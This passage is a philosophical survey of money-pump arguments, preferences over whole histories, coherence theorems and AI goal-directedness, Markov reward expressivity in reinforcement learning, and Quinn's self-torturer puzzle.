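| 0 | 1 | A-A-A-A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 6 | A-A-B-B | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 12 | A-B-B-A | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 8 | A-B-C-A | 9 | 3 | 6 |

Like the coffee drinker's count of changes, the score gives a complete and transitive ranking of the histories. After A-B-C-A, the traveller is back in A and has paid three fares, like the victim of a money pump. But the traveller prefers this history, which scores 6, to staying in A, which scores 0. The ranking is the same before departure, on each day of the trip and afterwards, so the traveller never wishes they had stayed at home.

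The traveller also doesn't pay for things they could have for free. If offered a free lift to B, they would take it. If the fare rose to 4, each change would bring a net loss of 1, so they would stay in A. If someone asked them to pay to be left alone in A, as the dean asked the academic, they would refuse, because staying in A is the worst of the 27 histories even when it costs nothing.

Several readers of nostalgebraist's post defended travellers like this one. One imagined a person who wants to travel endlessly from Chicago to New York to San Francisco and back to Chicago, and thought the wish perhaps silly and wasteful but not illogical. Another said that someone who pays for every lap is still rational by the standards of orthodox decision theory, as long as that is the history they want.

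The defence works here because the traveller's liking for change produces the cycle. It is harder to use for someone who starts with a cycle among the cities themselves. If they hold only that B is better than A, C better than B, and A better than C, it doesn't follow that A-B-C-A is better or worse than A-A-A-A. To rank the two histories, they would need a further preference, such as the traveller's enjoyment of change.

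The defence also needs one ranking that holds throughout the trip. A complete history contains every day of the week, so "it is Friday" doesn't distinguish one history from another. Suppose the traveller prefers A-B-C-A to A-B-C-C on the first day and has the opposite preference on the third. The traveller is comparing the same two histories on both days, so their preference has changed. The change may be reasonable, but describing the outcomes as histories doesn't remove it.

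### Next Monday's shirt

Some cycles are still unacceptable when outcomes are whole histories. For example, three histories that differ only on one date all belong to the set that the agent ranks, so transitivity forbids a cycle among them.

The traveller satisfies this condition. After A-B-C, ending in A or B gives a score of 6 and ending in C gives 4. After A-B-A, ending in B or C gives 6 and ending in A gives 4. The traveller's ranking of cities for the fourth day depends on the first three days, but once those are fixed, there is always a ranking. Someone who, after A-B-C, preferred ending in A to ending in B, B to C, and C to A would violate transitivity. They couldn't defend these preferences by pointing to an interesting journey, because the journey up to the fourth day is the same in all three cases.

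A reader's example in the discussion of *a confusion about preference orderings* shows how such a cycle can cost money. Someone likes to wear a green shirt at weekends and a red one on weekdays, and pays $1 to swap shirts every Saturday and every Monday. They spend about $104 a year switching between the same two shirts. But they get the shirt they want each day, so nobody is exploiting them.

Suppose that for next Monday the same person prefers yellow to red, green to yellow, and red to green. They hold a ticket for a red shirt on that day. They trade it for a yellow ticket, trade the yellow ticket for a green one, and then pay $1 to trade the green ticket for the original red one. On Monday they wear a red shirt, as they would have without trading, and have $1 less.

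The tickets separate the date of the trade from the date the shirt is worn. All the trades happen this week and concern the same Monday. In the traveller's case, the last day in A is a different day from the first. The ticket-holder can't draw a similar distinction, because there is only one Monday and only one shirt to wear on it.

Planning ahead might protect the ticket-holder from the earlier money pump, as it did the academic, but not from the Upfront Money Pump. The seller announces three offers to the holder of the red ticket: to go away for $1, then to swap red for green, and finally to swap red for yellow. Like the academic, the ticket-holder pays the $1 at once. The outcomes in this version are sets of histories that differ in Monday's shirt and in money.

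Another comment on the post describes a restaurant customer who cares only about which pizza they eat and how much money they leave with. They prefer pizza B to A, C to B, and A to C. The waiter takes their order, then offers one chance to change it for $1. Whatever they ordered, they prefer another pizza and pay to switch to it, although they could have ordered it for free. In another version, the waiter rolls a die and offers a $1 change only after a six, then rolls again. Each change has a five-in-six chance of being the last, so the customer has little reason to refuse it for fear of further changes. If they always accept, there is a 1-in-216 chance that they return to their original order and pay at least $3. This version assumes that a small chance of further offers doesn't outweigh the customer's preference for the next pizza.

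All these losses depend on the agent not caring about the trades themselves. The person with the shirts cares only about what they wear each day and how much money they have. So a red shirt after three swaps is the same to them as a red shirt after none, apart from the dollar. If they enjoyed swapping tickets as much as the traveller enjoys changing cities, a dollar might be a fair price for the swaps.

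The reader who proposed the example thinks this condition is safe to assume for human beings. That seems right for tickets, since few people swap them for fun, but less so for homes and jobs. Someone who wants to avoid the pump could insist that even swapping tickets creates a new outcome. Whether they may insist on this depends on how finely an agent may reasonably describe outcomes.

Someone who enjoys going round from A to B to C could still be money-pumped. If their preferences among next month's tours formed a cycle, and they were indifferent to the trading itself, a dealer selling tickets for those tours could exploit them in the same way. The traveller in the table is safe because each tour has a score, so their preferences among tours can't form a cycle.

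### What can no longer be traded

On the first day of the trip, all 27 histories are still possible. After the traveller moves to B, 9 remain. After the move to C, 3 remain, all beginning A-B-C, so nobody can now sell the traveller A-A-A-A. Time works like money on nostalgebraist's helix, except that someone could conceivably give the traveller $3, but nobody can give back a day that has passed.

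A money pump that has to return the agent to the original outcome therefore can't use histories that have already diverged from that outcome. The dealer must finish trading before the date the goods concern, since a ticket for Monday's shirt is worthless on Tuesday. At any moment, the dealer can offer only histories that share the agent's actual past.

Exploitation is still possible within those limits. On the evening of the third day, the traveller can spend the fourth in A, B or C. If their preferences among these three endings formed a cycle, a dealer could use the upfront version and collect a single payment. The earlier days being over wouldn't matter, because they would be the same in every history on offer.

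Cycles among histories that diverge early are harder to exploit. Suppose someone's preferences cycle among the tours A-A-A-A, A-B-C-A and A-C-B-A. Only one of the three is still possible by the second day, so the dealer has to sell the tours before departure, which is easy to arrange for a four-day trip. But if the histories are complete lives that differ from birth onwards, the person can't trade before they diverge. The money-pump argument then gives no direct reason to reject the cycle, though it may still be irrational for some other reason.

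### Whether anyone can rank complete histories

The reader who proposed the tickets also thinks that, strictly speaking, preferences range over histories of the entire universe, specified in full detail, and that anything less specific is a useful approximation. Nostalgebraist replies that such a theory would have little to do with real decisions. Outside science fiction and thought experiments, nobody chooses between two complete specifications of the rest of their life. People also don't find ready-made preferences between such lives when they look for them. They would have to work them out from their preferences about the particular events in each life, which are the preferences they use to make decisions.

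The number of possible histories supports this complaint. Choosing among three cities every day for a year gives 3³⁶⁵ histories, or about 10¹⁷⁴, even if each history includes only the city. Another reader thought that decision theory, taken to this limit, would contain only one choice, between entire futures, and called this absurdly impractical.

The defender of histories replies that people can compare large sets of histories without comparing their members one by one, because most details make no difference to anyone. For example, nobody feels a preference between getting $100 when the universe was in one state five billion years ago and getting $100 when it was in another. People can tell that they are indifferent between these as easily as they can tell that they prefer $100 to $10. For practical purposes, then, an outcome is a set of histories that are alike in everything the agent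 cares about, such as all those in which the agent wears a red shirt next Monday and has $1,000.

For the traveller, the 27 histories fall into four such sets, one for each row of the table. The 10¹⁷⁴ histories of a year fall into 365 sets, since the number of changes ranges from 0 to 364. The traveller can rank all of them by the rule that more changes are better.

Sometimes a choice leaves open something the agent does care about. Richard Jeffrey's version of decision theory, which one participant in the discussion recommends here, handles this with probabilities. The value of a set of histories E is the average of their values, weighted by how likely each history h is if E comes about:

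U(E) = Σ P(h | E) × U(h).

Suppose the traveller has spent two days in A and is deciding whether to go to B for the third. A strike has an even chance of preventing travel on the fourth day. If there is no strike, the traveller will change city that day. Going to B leads to A-A-B-B, with a score of 2, or A-A-B-C, with a score of 4, so its value is 3. Staying leads to A-A-A-A, with a score of 0, or a history such as A-A-A-B, with a score of 2, so its value is 1. The traveller should go, and can work this out without considering any other histories.

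Sets of histories also answer a different objection, raised by nostalgebraist. If decision theory were about complete histories, the objection goes, money pumps and diachronic Dutch books (in which the bets come at different times) would rest on a simple misunderstanding of the theory. Yet many people take both arguments seriously. The ticket example shows how both can make sense, as long as the agent doesn't care about the trades themselves. Each trade is a choice about which set the actual history will belong to, and an agent can make several such choices in a row before that is settled.

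Nostalgebraist is probably right about the psychology. The traveller arrives at a score of 6 for A-B-C-A by adding up three changes of city, without drawing on any direct feeling about the whole sequence. But each change involves two days, so this doesn't show that preferences must order momentary states. A person can build a ranking of histories from smaller pieces that are not states at a single time.

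Nostalgebraist also objects that hardly any preferences over complete histories would count as irrational. The example of tickets for a shirt next Monday works as a reply only for people who don't care how they got the shirt.

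## The objection that histories make every choice consistent

If the outcomes are whole histories, anything an agent does fits some utility function. Rohin Shah, who works on AI safety, raised this objection to Yudkowsky's claim that sufficiently optimised agents will appear coherent, that is, look like expected utility maximisers. It is a sharper form of nostalgebraist's complaint that hardly any preferences over complete histories would count as irrational. Broome gives a version that concerns how finely one may describe outcomes.

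### A utility function for any behaviour

A policy is a rule that fixes what an agent does after every possible course of events. Shah's construction works for any policy. It gives a history a utility of 1 if every action in it is the one the policy prescribes, and 0 otherwise. An agent who follows the policy is certain to get 1, the highest possible utility, so no other policy has a higher expected utility.

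For example, the academic who pays the dean $20 to be left alone maximises a function that gives 1 to paying at once and 0 to everything else. If the academic had refused all three offers, a different function would have fitted just as well. The construction even fits an agent that acts at random, if the function gives 1 to every history the agent might produce.

These functions are crude, but they meet the conditions of the theorems. A ranking with two levels is complete and transitive, and an agent who ranks lotteries by the expected value of such a function satisfies the other von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms too. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* argues that whatever an agent has done, it could have a utility function that rates that history above every other. So coherence doesn't imply goal-directed behaviour, on any definition of "goal-directed"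 that excludes some behaviour.

When outcomes are whole histories, observed behaviour alone can't violate the axioms. A cycle takes at least three choices among the same outcomes, and an agent chooses among whole histories only once. The lack of violations therefore has little to do with how consistent the agent is.

### Cycles that behaviour doesn't reveal

Preferences over histories can still be cyclic. Suppose someone sincerely reports, before leaving, that their preferences among the tours A-A-A-A, A-B-C-A and A-C-B-A form a cycle. Whichever tour they take, Shah's construction supplies a function that ranks it highest. That function fits the trip, but no function can represent the reported preferences. This person violates transitivity, although nobody could tell from watching them travel.

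An observer who sees more choices can find a cycle in them only by assuming that some differences between histories don't matter to the agent. Even if the person traded tickets for the three tours in a circle before departure, a utility function on histories could assign value to the trades themselves. The same problem arises if the observer restarts a computer program from the same saved state and offers it a different pair of tours each time, because the program's utility function might treat "A-A-A-A when the alternative was A-B-C-A" as a separate outcome.

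The objection is therefore most damaging to those who define preferences by choices. Grace (2021) rejects that definition in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*. She argues that rationalising a sequence of actions doesn't show that an agent is coherent, because coherence depends on the preferences and beliefs it actually has. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, replied in the discussion below her post that nobody has a satisfactory account of these internal features. He pointed out that Grace explains a preference as a tendency to bring about some outcomes rather than others, which is behaviour again. He compared utility to a computer-game character's health points, which are well defined within the game but a poor guide to designing an artificial liver.

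Ngo's reply has more force for machines than for people. The person with the three tickets can sincerely say which tours they prefer. What they say is imperfect evidence, but it isn't a choice among tours, so Shah's construction doesn't explain it away.

### Ngo's two definitions

Ngo had already examined Shah's objection in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019). He begins with a mismatch. The von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms concern an agent's preferences at one time, among outcomes of which only one can happen, whereas Yudkowsky's claim concerns behaviour over time. Applying the axioms to behaviour therefore requires a new definition of coherence, and Ngo considers two:

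- **Coherence over states.** An outcome is the state of the world at one instant. An agent is coherent if some utility function gives each state a fixed value and the agent always takes the action with the highest expected total, counting the states that would follow if it went on choosing as well as possible.
- **Coherence over trajectories.** An outcome is a complete course of the world from beginning to end. An agent is coherent if its choices fit some utility function on these trajectories.

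Someone who pays to go around Yudkowsky's three cities and back to San Francisco, when they could have stayed there, has incoherent preferences if those preferences are over states. If their preferences are over trajectories, the trip shows only that they prefer going in a circle, and any other choice would likewise show only a preference for the trajectory they chose. Since Yudkowsky treats the trip as incoherent, Ngo infers that he must have states in mind, but no theorem requires a utility function to be defined over states.

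Ngo also finds the definition over states too narrow. Suppose an author wants to write a book that at least one person reads every year for the next thousand years. A single state might not contain enough information to show whether this has happened, since records can disappear or be false. Shah gave him the example of a musician who wants to play a whole song and wouldn't be satisfied with playing only the last note while falsely believing they had played the rest. It would be strange for a theory of rationality to prohibit such ordinary ambitions.

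In another respect, the definition is too permissive. The traveller who returns to San Francisco is older, perhaps sunburned, and remembers the trip. Strictly speaking, this is a new state, so the circular trip shows incoherence over states only if one groups states by the features that people consider important. Ngo concludes that formal coherence is a poor predictor of real behaviour, and he prefers Shah's informal notion of goal-directedness, which is openly subjective. He later added a note saying that he stood by the post's overall argument but was no longer confident that the two definitions were useful.

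His examples show that the axioms don't determine whether preferences should be over states or trajectories. Formal conditions can still be useful, because some possibilities lie between valuing single states and valuing whole histories in any way at all. Someone who proposes one of these can work out exactly which behaviour it excludes, even if the choice of condition remains a matter of judgement.

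### Restrictions on what utility may depend on

The table lists several restrictions on the utility function for the earlier example of four-day trips that start in A, with a fare of 1 for each change of city and direct travel between any two cities. The middle column gives the number of values one can choose freely, apart from the fare, and the last column shows what each restriction implies for the round trip A-B-C-A.

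| What utility may depend on | Free numbers | Can A-B-C-A be the best trip? |
|---|---|---|
| The final city and the money left | 3 | no |
| The city each day, with the same values every day | 3 | no |
| The city each day, with values that vary by date | 12 | yes |
| Each move or stay | 9 | yes |
| The whole history | 27 | yes |

In every row, a utility function ranks all 27 histories, so the preferences over them are complete and transitive. The "no" in two rows therefore comes entirely from the restrictions on the utility function, not from transitivity.

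### When only the final state matters

Wentworth and Lorell (2024), in *A simple toy coherence theorem*, answer the objection by imposing one of the strictest conditions, that only the state on the last day has value. Their world is deterministic, and the agent's action depends only on the date and its current state. They exclude the case in which all final states are equally valuable, because every policy is then optimal. They prove that some policies are not optimal under any other assignment of values.

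For example, suppose travel is free and someone's policy is to stay wherever they are. On the last day, with all three cities within reach, staying in A is optimal only if A is at least as valuable as B and C, and likewise for staying in B or C. The policy is therefore optimal only if the three cities are equally valuable. The same is true of the policy of always moving from A to B, from B to C and from C to A.

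The general proof works backwards from the last day. The value of being in state s at time t is the value of the best state within reach at the next step:

V(s, t) = max V(s′, t + 1), over all s′ that the agent can reach from s.

If, at a given time, the policy goes to X rather than Y from one state and to Y rather than X from another, it can be optimal in both cases only if X and Y have the same value at that time. The final states the policy reaches from X and Y must then have the same value too. Each inconsistency of this kind ties two final states, and if the ties connect all of them, the policy is optimal only when all final states have the same value. If some remain unconnected, Wentworth and Lorell rank the groups of tied states by the policy's choices and number them in that order, which gives values that are not all equal and for which the policy is optimal.

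The proof involves no dealer or trades, so Wentworth and Lorell see it as a reply to people who dismiss coherence because nobody will ever try to money-pump them. But it assumes that nothing before the last day has value. Without that assumption, every policy would be optimal for some set of rewards, because one could reward each thing the policy does so heavily that nothing later could outweigh it. They conclude that coherence arguments have content when an agent acts now for the sake of something distant. They also warn that the proof fails if the agent is uncertain about its present state.

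The theorem also doesn't rule out travelling in circles on the way. Someone who cares only about where they end up can circle the three cities for a month and then go to A. The table excludes A-B-C-A because the final state there includes money, and A-A-A-A ends in the same city with 3 more. Without an assumption such as that more money is better, a single trip is no evidence of incoherence even under this condition, because an observer can always suppose that the traveller wanted to end up where they did. Wentworth and Lorell's inconsistency is between what the agent does in one state and what it would do in another at the same time, and on a single trip the agent is in only one state at a time.

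### When every day counts in the same way

Now suppose that each day has its own value, which depends on the city and on any fare paid that day. A day in A is worth 5, a day in B is worth 4 and a day in C is worth 3, and a fare reduces the day's value by 1. Someone who circles endlessly from A to B to C averages (5 + 4 + 3)/3 − 1 = 3 a day, while someone who stays in A gets 5.

Different values for the cities wouldn't make the round trip A-B-C-A optimal. If A is the best city, the traveller should stay there. If B or C is the best, they should go straight there and stay. Either way, they would spend every day in a city at least as good and pay fewer fares. So anyone who pays for the round trip must either care about something besides the cities and the fares or be making a mistake.

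Two conditions lead to this kind of utility function. One is time separability, which fails for the coffee drinker whose preferences for Wednesday depend on Tuesday's cup. The other is stationarity, for which Tjalling Koopmans's 1960 paper on utility and impatience is the classic source. Suppose that two sequences begin with the same day. Stationarity means that the ranking stays the same if one removes that day from both and moves everything else a day earlier. Together with some technical assumptions, the two conditions give a sequence of states s₁, s₂, s₃ and so on the value

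v(s₁) + γv(s₂) + γ²v(s₃) + …,

where v is the same function every day and γ is a positive number that measures how much tomorrow counts compared with today. If γ is 1, the value is a plain sum. The round trip loses for any γ, because the alternative is at least as good on each day taken separately.

Most of the exclusions come from stationarity. Without it, separability allows each date to have its own values. One could then value A at 10 on the first day, B at 10 on the second, C at 10 on the third and A at 10 on the fourth, and everything else at 0. The trip A-B-C-A would score 40 − 3 = 37, more than any other. One can do this for any itinerary, so separability alone rules out none. It does rule out some combinations of preferences, such as preferring to end in B after a day in A but to end in C after a day in B, when the fares are the same.

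It also matters whether one adds up the daily values or averages them. Someone who makes a single round trip and then stays in A for ever gets 3 + 2 + 4 = 9 over the three days of travel, instead of the 15 from staying in A. Their total stays 6 behind, but their average approaches 5, so their long-run average is the same as if they had never left. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), which compares several ways of defining goals for learning machines, uses the same feature in a proof. If two policies repeat one action for ever and take any other action at most once, long-run averages can't rank one above the other.

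### When moves count too

The traveller who enjoys changing cities values something that involves two days. Suppose each move adds 4 to the earlier values. Circling then averages 4 − 1 + 4 = 7 a day, while staying in A still gives 5. The circular trip, which used to be a waste of money, is now better than staying in A, although the traveller is just as consistent as before.

Circling still isn't the best plan. Going back and forth between A and B averages 4.5 − 1 + 4 = 7.5, because it provides just as many moves and avoids C. The full circle is best only if the traveller values particular moves. If only the moves from A to B, from B to C and from C to A are worth 4, circling still averages 7, but going back and forth averages 5.5. So a liking for change isn't enough to explain why someone keeps circling through C, the worst city.

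Utility of this form can still be a sum over time, but it adds up the values of moves and stays instead of the values of states. Researchers have studied which preferences such sums can express in reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to maximise the rewards it receives step by step. They call a reward Markov if it depends only on the latest step.

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, start from preferences over lotteries whose outcomes are finite histories. Each step of a history consists of an observation and an action, such as being in A and going to B. If the preferences satisfy the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms, there is a utility function u on histories. One can always convert u into rewards for individual steps by rewarding each step with the amount by which it raises the utility of the history so far.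 But an agent might need to remember its entire past to work out the next reward.

For rewards that depend on one step, Bowling and colleagues add an axiom called Temporal γ-Indifference. Let t be a step and let X and Y be any two histories, or lotteries over histories, that could follow it. Write t·X for t followed by X. The axiom requires a number γ(t) between 0 and 1 such that

u(t·X) − u(t·Y) = γ(t) × (u(X) − u(Y)).

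The axiom is an indifference between lotteries, stated without utilities. When γ(t) is 1, for example, the agent is indifferent between a lottery with equal chances of t·X and Y and one with equal chances of t·Y and X. The step t is equally likely in both lotteries, and the agent doesn't mind whether it delays history X or history Y.

Taking Y to be the empty history, with a utility of 0, gives

u(t·X) = r(t) + γ(t)u(X),

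where r(t) is the utility of the single step t. The total utility of a history is therefore a sum of rewards for its steps, with each reward multiplied by the values of γ for the steps before it. Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences have this form if and only if they satisfy the four von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms and the new one. In effect, the past may change how much the future matters, or make it stop mattering, but it can't reverse the ranking of two futures.

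Because γ can vary between steps, this form can represent some goals that a plain sum of yearly values can't. In Ngo's example, the goal is for someone to read a certain book every year for a thousand years. A plain sum would treat 999 years as nearly a complete success. Suppose each step records the year and whether anyone read the book. Let γ be 1 after a year with a reader and 0 after a year without one, and give a reward of 1 for a reader in the thousandth year and no other rewards. The history then has a utility of 1 if someone reads the book every year, and 0 otherwise.

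### What single-step rewards can't express

A traveller must go to an island and back, each way by train or by boat, and wants to use a different means of transport for the return. The two mixed trips are therefore better than taking the train both ways or the boat both ways. These preferences over the four trips are transitive, but no reward on single steps expresses them, because the ranking of the two return journeys depends on the outward one. The traveller prefers to return by boat after going out by train, and by train after going out by boat.

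Adding up the rewards leads to the same conclusion. The two good trips together contain each of the four possible legs once, and so do the two bad trips. The two pairs therefore have the same total reward, so the good trips can't both be better than both bad ones.

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, use an abstract version of this case, in which an agent must choose a different action in each of two states. If both acceptable policies are optimal, then both actions are optimal in both states, so the two unacceptable policies are optimal too. Their other example is always moving in the same direction on a grid, where the state records only the agent's position. No Markov reward makes the four policies of always going left, right, up or down better than all others.

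Abel and colleagues consider three kinds of task: a set of acceptable policies, a partial ordering of policies, and a partial ordering of histories of a fixed length. They prove that for each kind, there is an environment and a task that no Markov reward captures. They also give algorithms that find a suitable reward whenever one exists, in time polynomial in the size of the problem.

To find out how common such failures are, they drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting of several small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly all settings, some sets had no suitable reward, and the share with one fell as the policies in a set became less alike. The experiment shows that the failures aren't confined to contrived cases, though random sets of policies are hardly a sample of what people want.

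Some of the failures come from preferences about what an agent would do in states it never reaches, not from combining steps. Abel and colleagues describe two policies that differ only in this way. No reward distinguishes them, and neither does a utility function on histories, because both policies produce the same history. Similarly, someone may care about what they would have done if tempted, but even a complete history doesn't include that. Bowling and colleagues exclude such preferences by assuming that goals concern what actually happens.

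The island traveller's case is easily fixed by including in the state how the traveller went out. "Returning by boat after going out by train" is then a single step, and a reward can favour it. Bowling and colleagues report that follow-up work by Abel and others removes the two-state problem by enriching the state in this way. They recommend the same remedy for an agent that dislikes variable results, which prefers a low second reward after a high first one and a high second reward after a low first one. But if one keeps adding to the state until it contains the whole past, every utility function on histories becomes a reward on single steps. A restriction to single steps therefore excludes something only if one has already fixed what a state may contain. Ngo's sunburned traveller raised the same difficulty for values that attach to states.

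*On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) offers another remedy by showing that several Markov rewards together can characterise any set of deterministic policies. For the island traveller, one reward could count train journeys and another boat journeys, and a trip would be acceptable if it scored at least 1 on both. Bowling and colleagues point out that gaining this flexibility means violating one of the axioms. Suppose the traveller applies the test to expected scores. Tossing a coin between the train both ways and the boat both ways gives an expected score of 1 on each reward, so the gamble passes although both of its possible results fail, which violates independence.

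*On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* also considers rewards with a limited memory of past events, and goals written in a logic with terms such as "always" and "eventually". In an environment with two states and two actions, both can express an ordering of policies that Markov rewards can't. But Markov rewards can also express some orderings that the logic can't.

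If utility may depend on the history in any way, all of these preferences are allowed. So are Shah's artificial functions and the rules and commitments described in *Decision theory doesn't prove that useful strong AIs will*, such as never taking an illegal action or never being the first to betray a partner in a repeated game.

### What could justify a restriction

None of these restrictions follows from the axioms, so each needs its own argument. In some tasks, only the final state matters. A courier may care only whether the parcel arrives by Friday and place no value on the route itself. It is much harder to defend the claim that only the final state matters to agents in general. One reader of *A simple toy coherence theorem* asked for an argument that a superintelligent machine would belong to the restricted class. The reader suspected people of switching between the safe claim that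 some utility function represents an agent and the alarming claim that the agent pursues distant results. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem supports the alarming claim only for agents already known to care mainly about such results.

Separability and stationarity would be justified if all that mattered about a day were what happened on it, whatever the date. That is plausible for a headache but less so for a career or a friendship, where people care about what came before. According to Ngo, people who judge actions by moral rules or by the character they express care about trajectories rather than states, and nearly everyone does this some of the time. Requiring rational agents to value each day separately would therefore make much ordinary moral thought irrational, and the transitivity axiom does not justify that requirement.

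The reasons for restricting rewards to single steps are mostly practical. Abel and colleagues mention that such rewards are standard in reinforcement learning, that they fit the idea of an immediate gain or loss, and that the number of possible histories grows so fast with their length that learning from arbitrary rewards on histories would be very hard. These are good engineering reasons, but they don't show that it is irrational to want to return by a different route.

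Shah suggested a different kind of restriction in the discussion of Grace's post. He accepts that the coherence argument works if one assumes from the start that an agent cares about things and that those things are probably simple. His own artificial functions would then be unlikely, since most of them have to list what the agent does in every situation. But he thinks this assumes goal-directedness instead of deriving it. Simplicity also would not rule out every circular trip. "The more moves, the better" is about as simple as "the more days in A, the better", and someone who wants as many moves as possible has good reason to travel in circles.

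## The argument that whole lives can be ranked in a cycle

The traveller who pays to go round three cities does not have cyclic preferences, because one score ranks every possible trip. This defence works only if a person's preferences among complete histories form an order. Some philosophers describe people whose preferences among whole future lives form a cycle, with a seemingly good reason for each preference. Describing the outcomes more fully would not remove the cycle, because the outcomes are already complete lives.

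### The self-torturer

In *The puzzle of the self-torturer*, Quinn (1990) imagines a device that passes an electric current through the body. Its dial runs from 0 (off) to 1,000, and the wearer can't feel the difference between one setting and the next. Someone agrees to wear it, starting at 0. Each week he may try out different settings, after which the dial goes back to where it was. He then either leaves it there or receives $10,000 for moving it up by one. Apart from these trials, he can never lower the setting.

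Each step looks worth taking, because it brings $10,000 for an increase he can't feel. If he takes every step, he reaches 1,000 after about nineteen years. He then has $10 million but is in agony, and he would gladly give back the money to return to 0. So he prefers 1 to 0, 2 to 1, and so on up to 1,000, but he prefers 0 to 1,000.

Each of these options is a whole future life. Stopping at 300 means 300 weeks of slowly rising current, then the rest of his life at that setting with $3 million. Stopping at 301 means the same first 300 weeks, then a life one setting higher with another $10,000. He can compare all 1,001 lives before he starts, so the cycle doesn't come from a change of mind. He loses by ending up in a life he ranks below the one he gave up, unlike the academic in the dean's office, who is sold back the original option.

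White (2017) finds the same puzzle in the ordinary decision whether to eat a doughnut. Eating one today has a definite upside and no real downside, but the pleasure of eating one every day may not be worth the effects.

Quinn advises the self-torturer to pick an acceptable stopping point in advance and stick to it. But when he gets there, he will prefer the next setting, which will still be available. The advice therefore depends on resolute planning, which many decision theorists reject.

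### Whether some step must be a mistake

The simplest reply is that at least one step isn't worth taking. Suppose a function u measures how good each life is for him. Then

u(1,000) − u(0) = [u(1) − u(0)] + [u(2) − u(1)] + … + [u(1,000) − u(999)].

The left side is negative, because 1,000 is worse than 0, so at least one term on the right must be negative too.

This reply assumes much of what it is meant to prove. By the ordinal theorem, such a function can represent his preferences only if they are transitive, so someone who accepts the cycle will deny that any function represents them. The sum still shows that they have to give up the idea that the badness of the agony is made up of the badness of the steps that led to it.

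A step he can't feel may still be bad for him, though they might say it isn't. Two cups can taste the same to the coffee drinker and yet differ in how they compare with a third. In the same way, 300 and 301 may feel alike, while 301 feels worse than 250 and 300 doesn't. The weekly trials would allow him to find this out. It doesn't follow that the step from 300 to 301 is bad enough to outweigh $10,000, but he can't dismiss it just because he doesn't notice it at the time.

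In *Transitivity, the Sorites Paradox, and Similarity-Based Decision-Making*, Voorhoeve and Binmore consider the general case of someone who can repeat an action with a significant benefit and a negligible drawback. They defend transitivity by arguing that when two options are nearly alike in one respect, people tend to disregard it and decide by the other. Neighbouring settings on the self-torturer's device are nearly alike in pain, so someone who decides this way would choose between them by the money, whereas settings 0 and 1,000 differ greatly in both. If the self-torturer's preferences arise this way, each may seem compelling without being a reliable guide to which life is better.

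### Goals with no definite limit

Tenenbaum and Raffman, in *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, trace the problem to the kind of goal the self-torturer has. They call a project vague if nobody completes it at any definite moment. Writing a good book in a reasonable time is vague because no particular sentence makes the book good enough and no particular day makes it late. Living without too much pain is vague in the same way, since no single step up the dial ruins such a life, but enough steps do. The self-torturer may therefore have reason to take each step considered alone, and also reason not to take them all. The ordinary requirement to pursue one's ends then means that he must stop somewhere, but it doesn't specify a setting.

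According to *Do we have Vague Projects?* (2016), the interest in avoiding pain is a matter of degree, not vague, and it would be odd for a writer to aim for a vague standard of "good enough". If every increase in pain counts for something, we again have to ask which increase is bad enough to outweigh $10,000.

Another worry is that the self-torturer's puzzle rests on a sorites paradox, like the argument that removing all of a man's hairs can't make him bald because removing any one of them doesn't. Tenenbaum and Raffman deny this. Elson, in *Tenenbaum and Raffaman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites*, replies that their argument fails for the self-torturer and doesn't extend to most other vague projects. He holds that if such projects merely produce more sorites paradoxes, they give no reason to revise the orthodox theory of rational choice.

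### Choosing well with a cycle

Chrisoula Andreou defends the self-torturer's preferences in her book *Choosing Well* (2023) and faults only the policy of always acting on them. Thoma (2024) sets out and criticises this account in *Preferences*. Andreou distinguishes preferences, which compare options, from judgements that place an option in a category such as "good", "poor" or "terrible". The self-torturer judges some of the low settings good and the highest ones terrible. The boundaries between categories are vague, so no single step takes him clearly from one to the next. But Andreou requires that, barring surprises, his whole series of choices not leave him in a worse category than he could have reached. At some point he must therefore refuse a step he would prefer to take.

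In Andreou's view, preferences alone could never show that ending at 1,000 is irrational, because every setting is worse than some other. Thoma thinks they can, using a rule that Nicholas Miller devised in 1980 for tournaments. Option A covers option B if the agent prefers A to B and also prefers A to every option that is worse than B. The rule forbids choosing a covered option.

In a simplified example, the self-torturer's dial has only six settings, numbered 0 to 5. He prefers each setting to the one just below it. When two settings are further apart, he can feel the difference, and he prefers whichever comes earlier in the order 2, 1, 3, 0, 4, 5.

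| Setting | Settings it beats | Settings that cover it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4, 5 | 1, 2 |
| 1 | 0, 3, 4, 5 | none |
| 2 | 0, 1, 4, 5 | none |
| 3 | 0, 2, 5 | none |
| 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 0, 1, 2 |

The rule allows him to stop at 1, 2 or 3, so it excludes both the painful end and never starting. Stops 1, 2 and 3 still form a cycle, since he prefers 2 to 1, 3 to 2, and 1 to 3. If he is at 3, he has to refuse 4 although he prefers it. Thoma doesn't find this troubling, because anyone who chooses from a cycle has to pass up something they prefer. The rule also protects the academic by excluding A−. A covers A− because the two contracts compare in the same way with B and C, and A is better by $20.

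Other rules give different results. Thomas Schwartz's (1972) rule permits every option in a cycle if nothing outside the cycle beats any of them, so it would allow all six settings. Erik Carlson's rule is to choose the latest setting preferred to every earlier one, which selects setting 2. *Rational choice and the transitivity of betterness* objects that Carlson's rule gives setting 0 a special status, apparently only because the dial starts there.

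Thoma's solution requires her to reject the view, which Brian Hedden defends, that all requirements of rationality concern a single time. She also doubts that the ultimate aim of rationality is to satisfy preferences between options. People usually begin with attitudes to particular features, such as wanting less pain and more money, and can make mistakes when combining them. Someone who prefers an option that is worse in one respect and better in none has made such a mistake, and should choose the other option despite that preference. Thoma thinks judgements like "good" and "terrible" can go wrong in the same way, so she doesn't accept them as a separate standard either. On her view, the self-torturer's preferences may misrepresent what he cares about, so one of the steps may have been a mistake after all.

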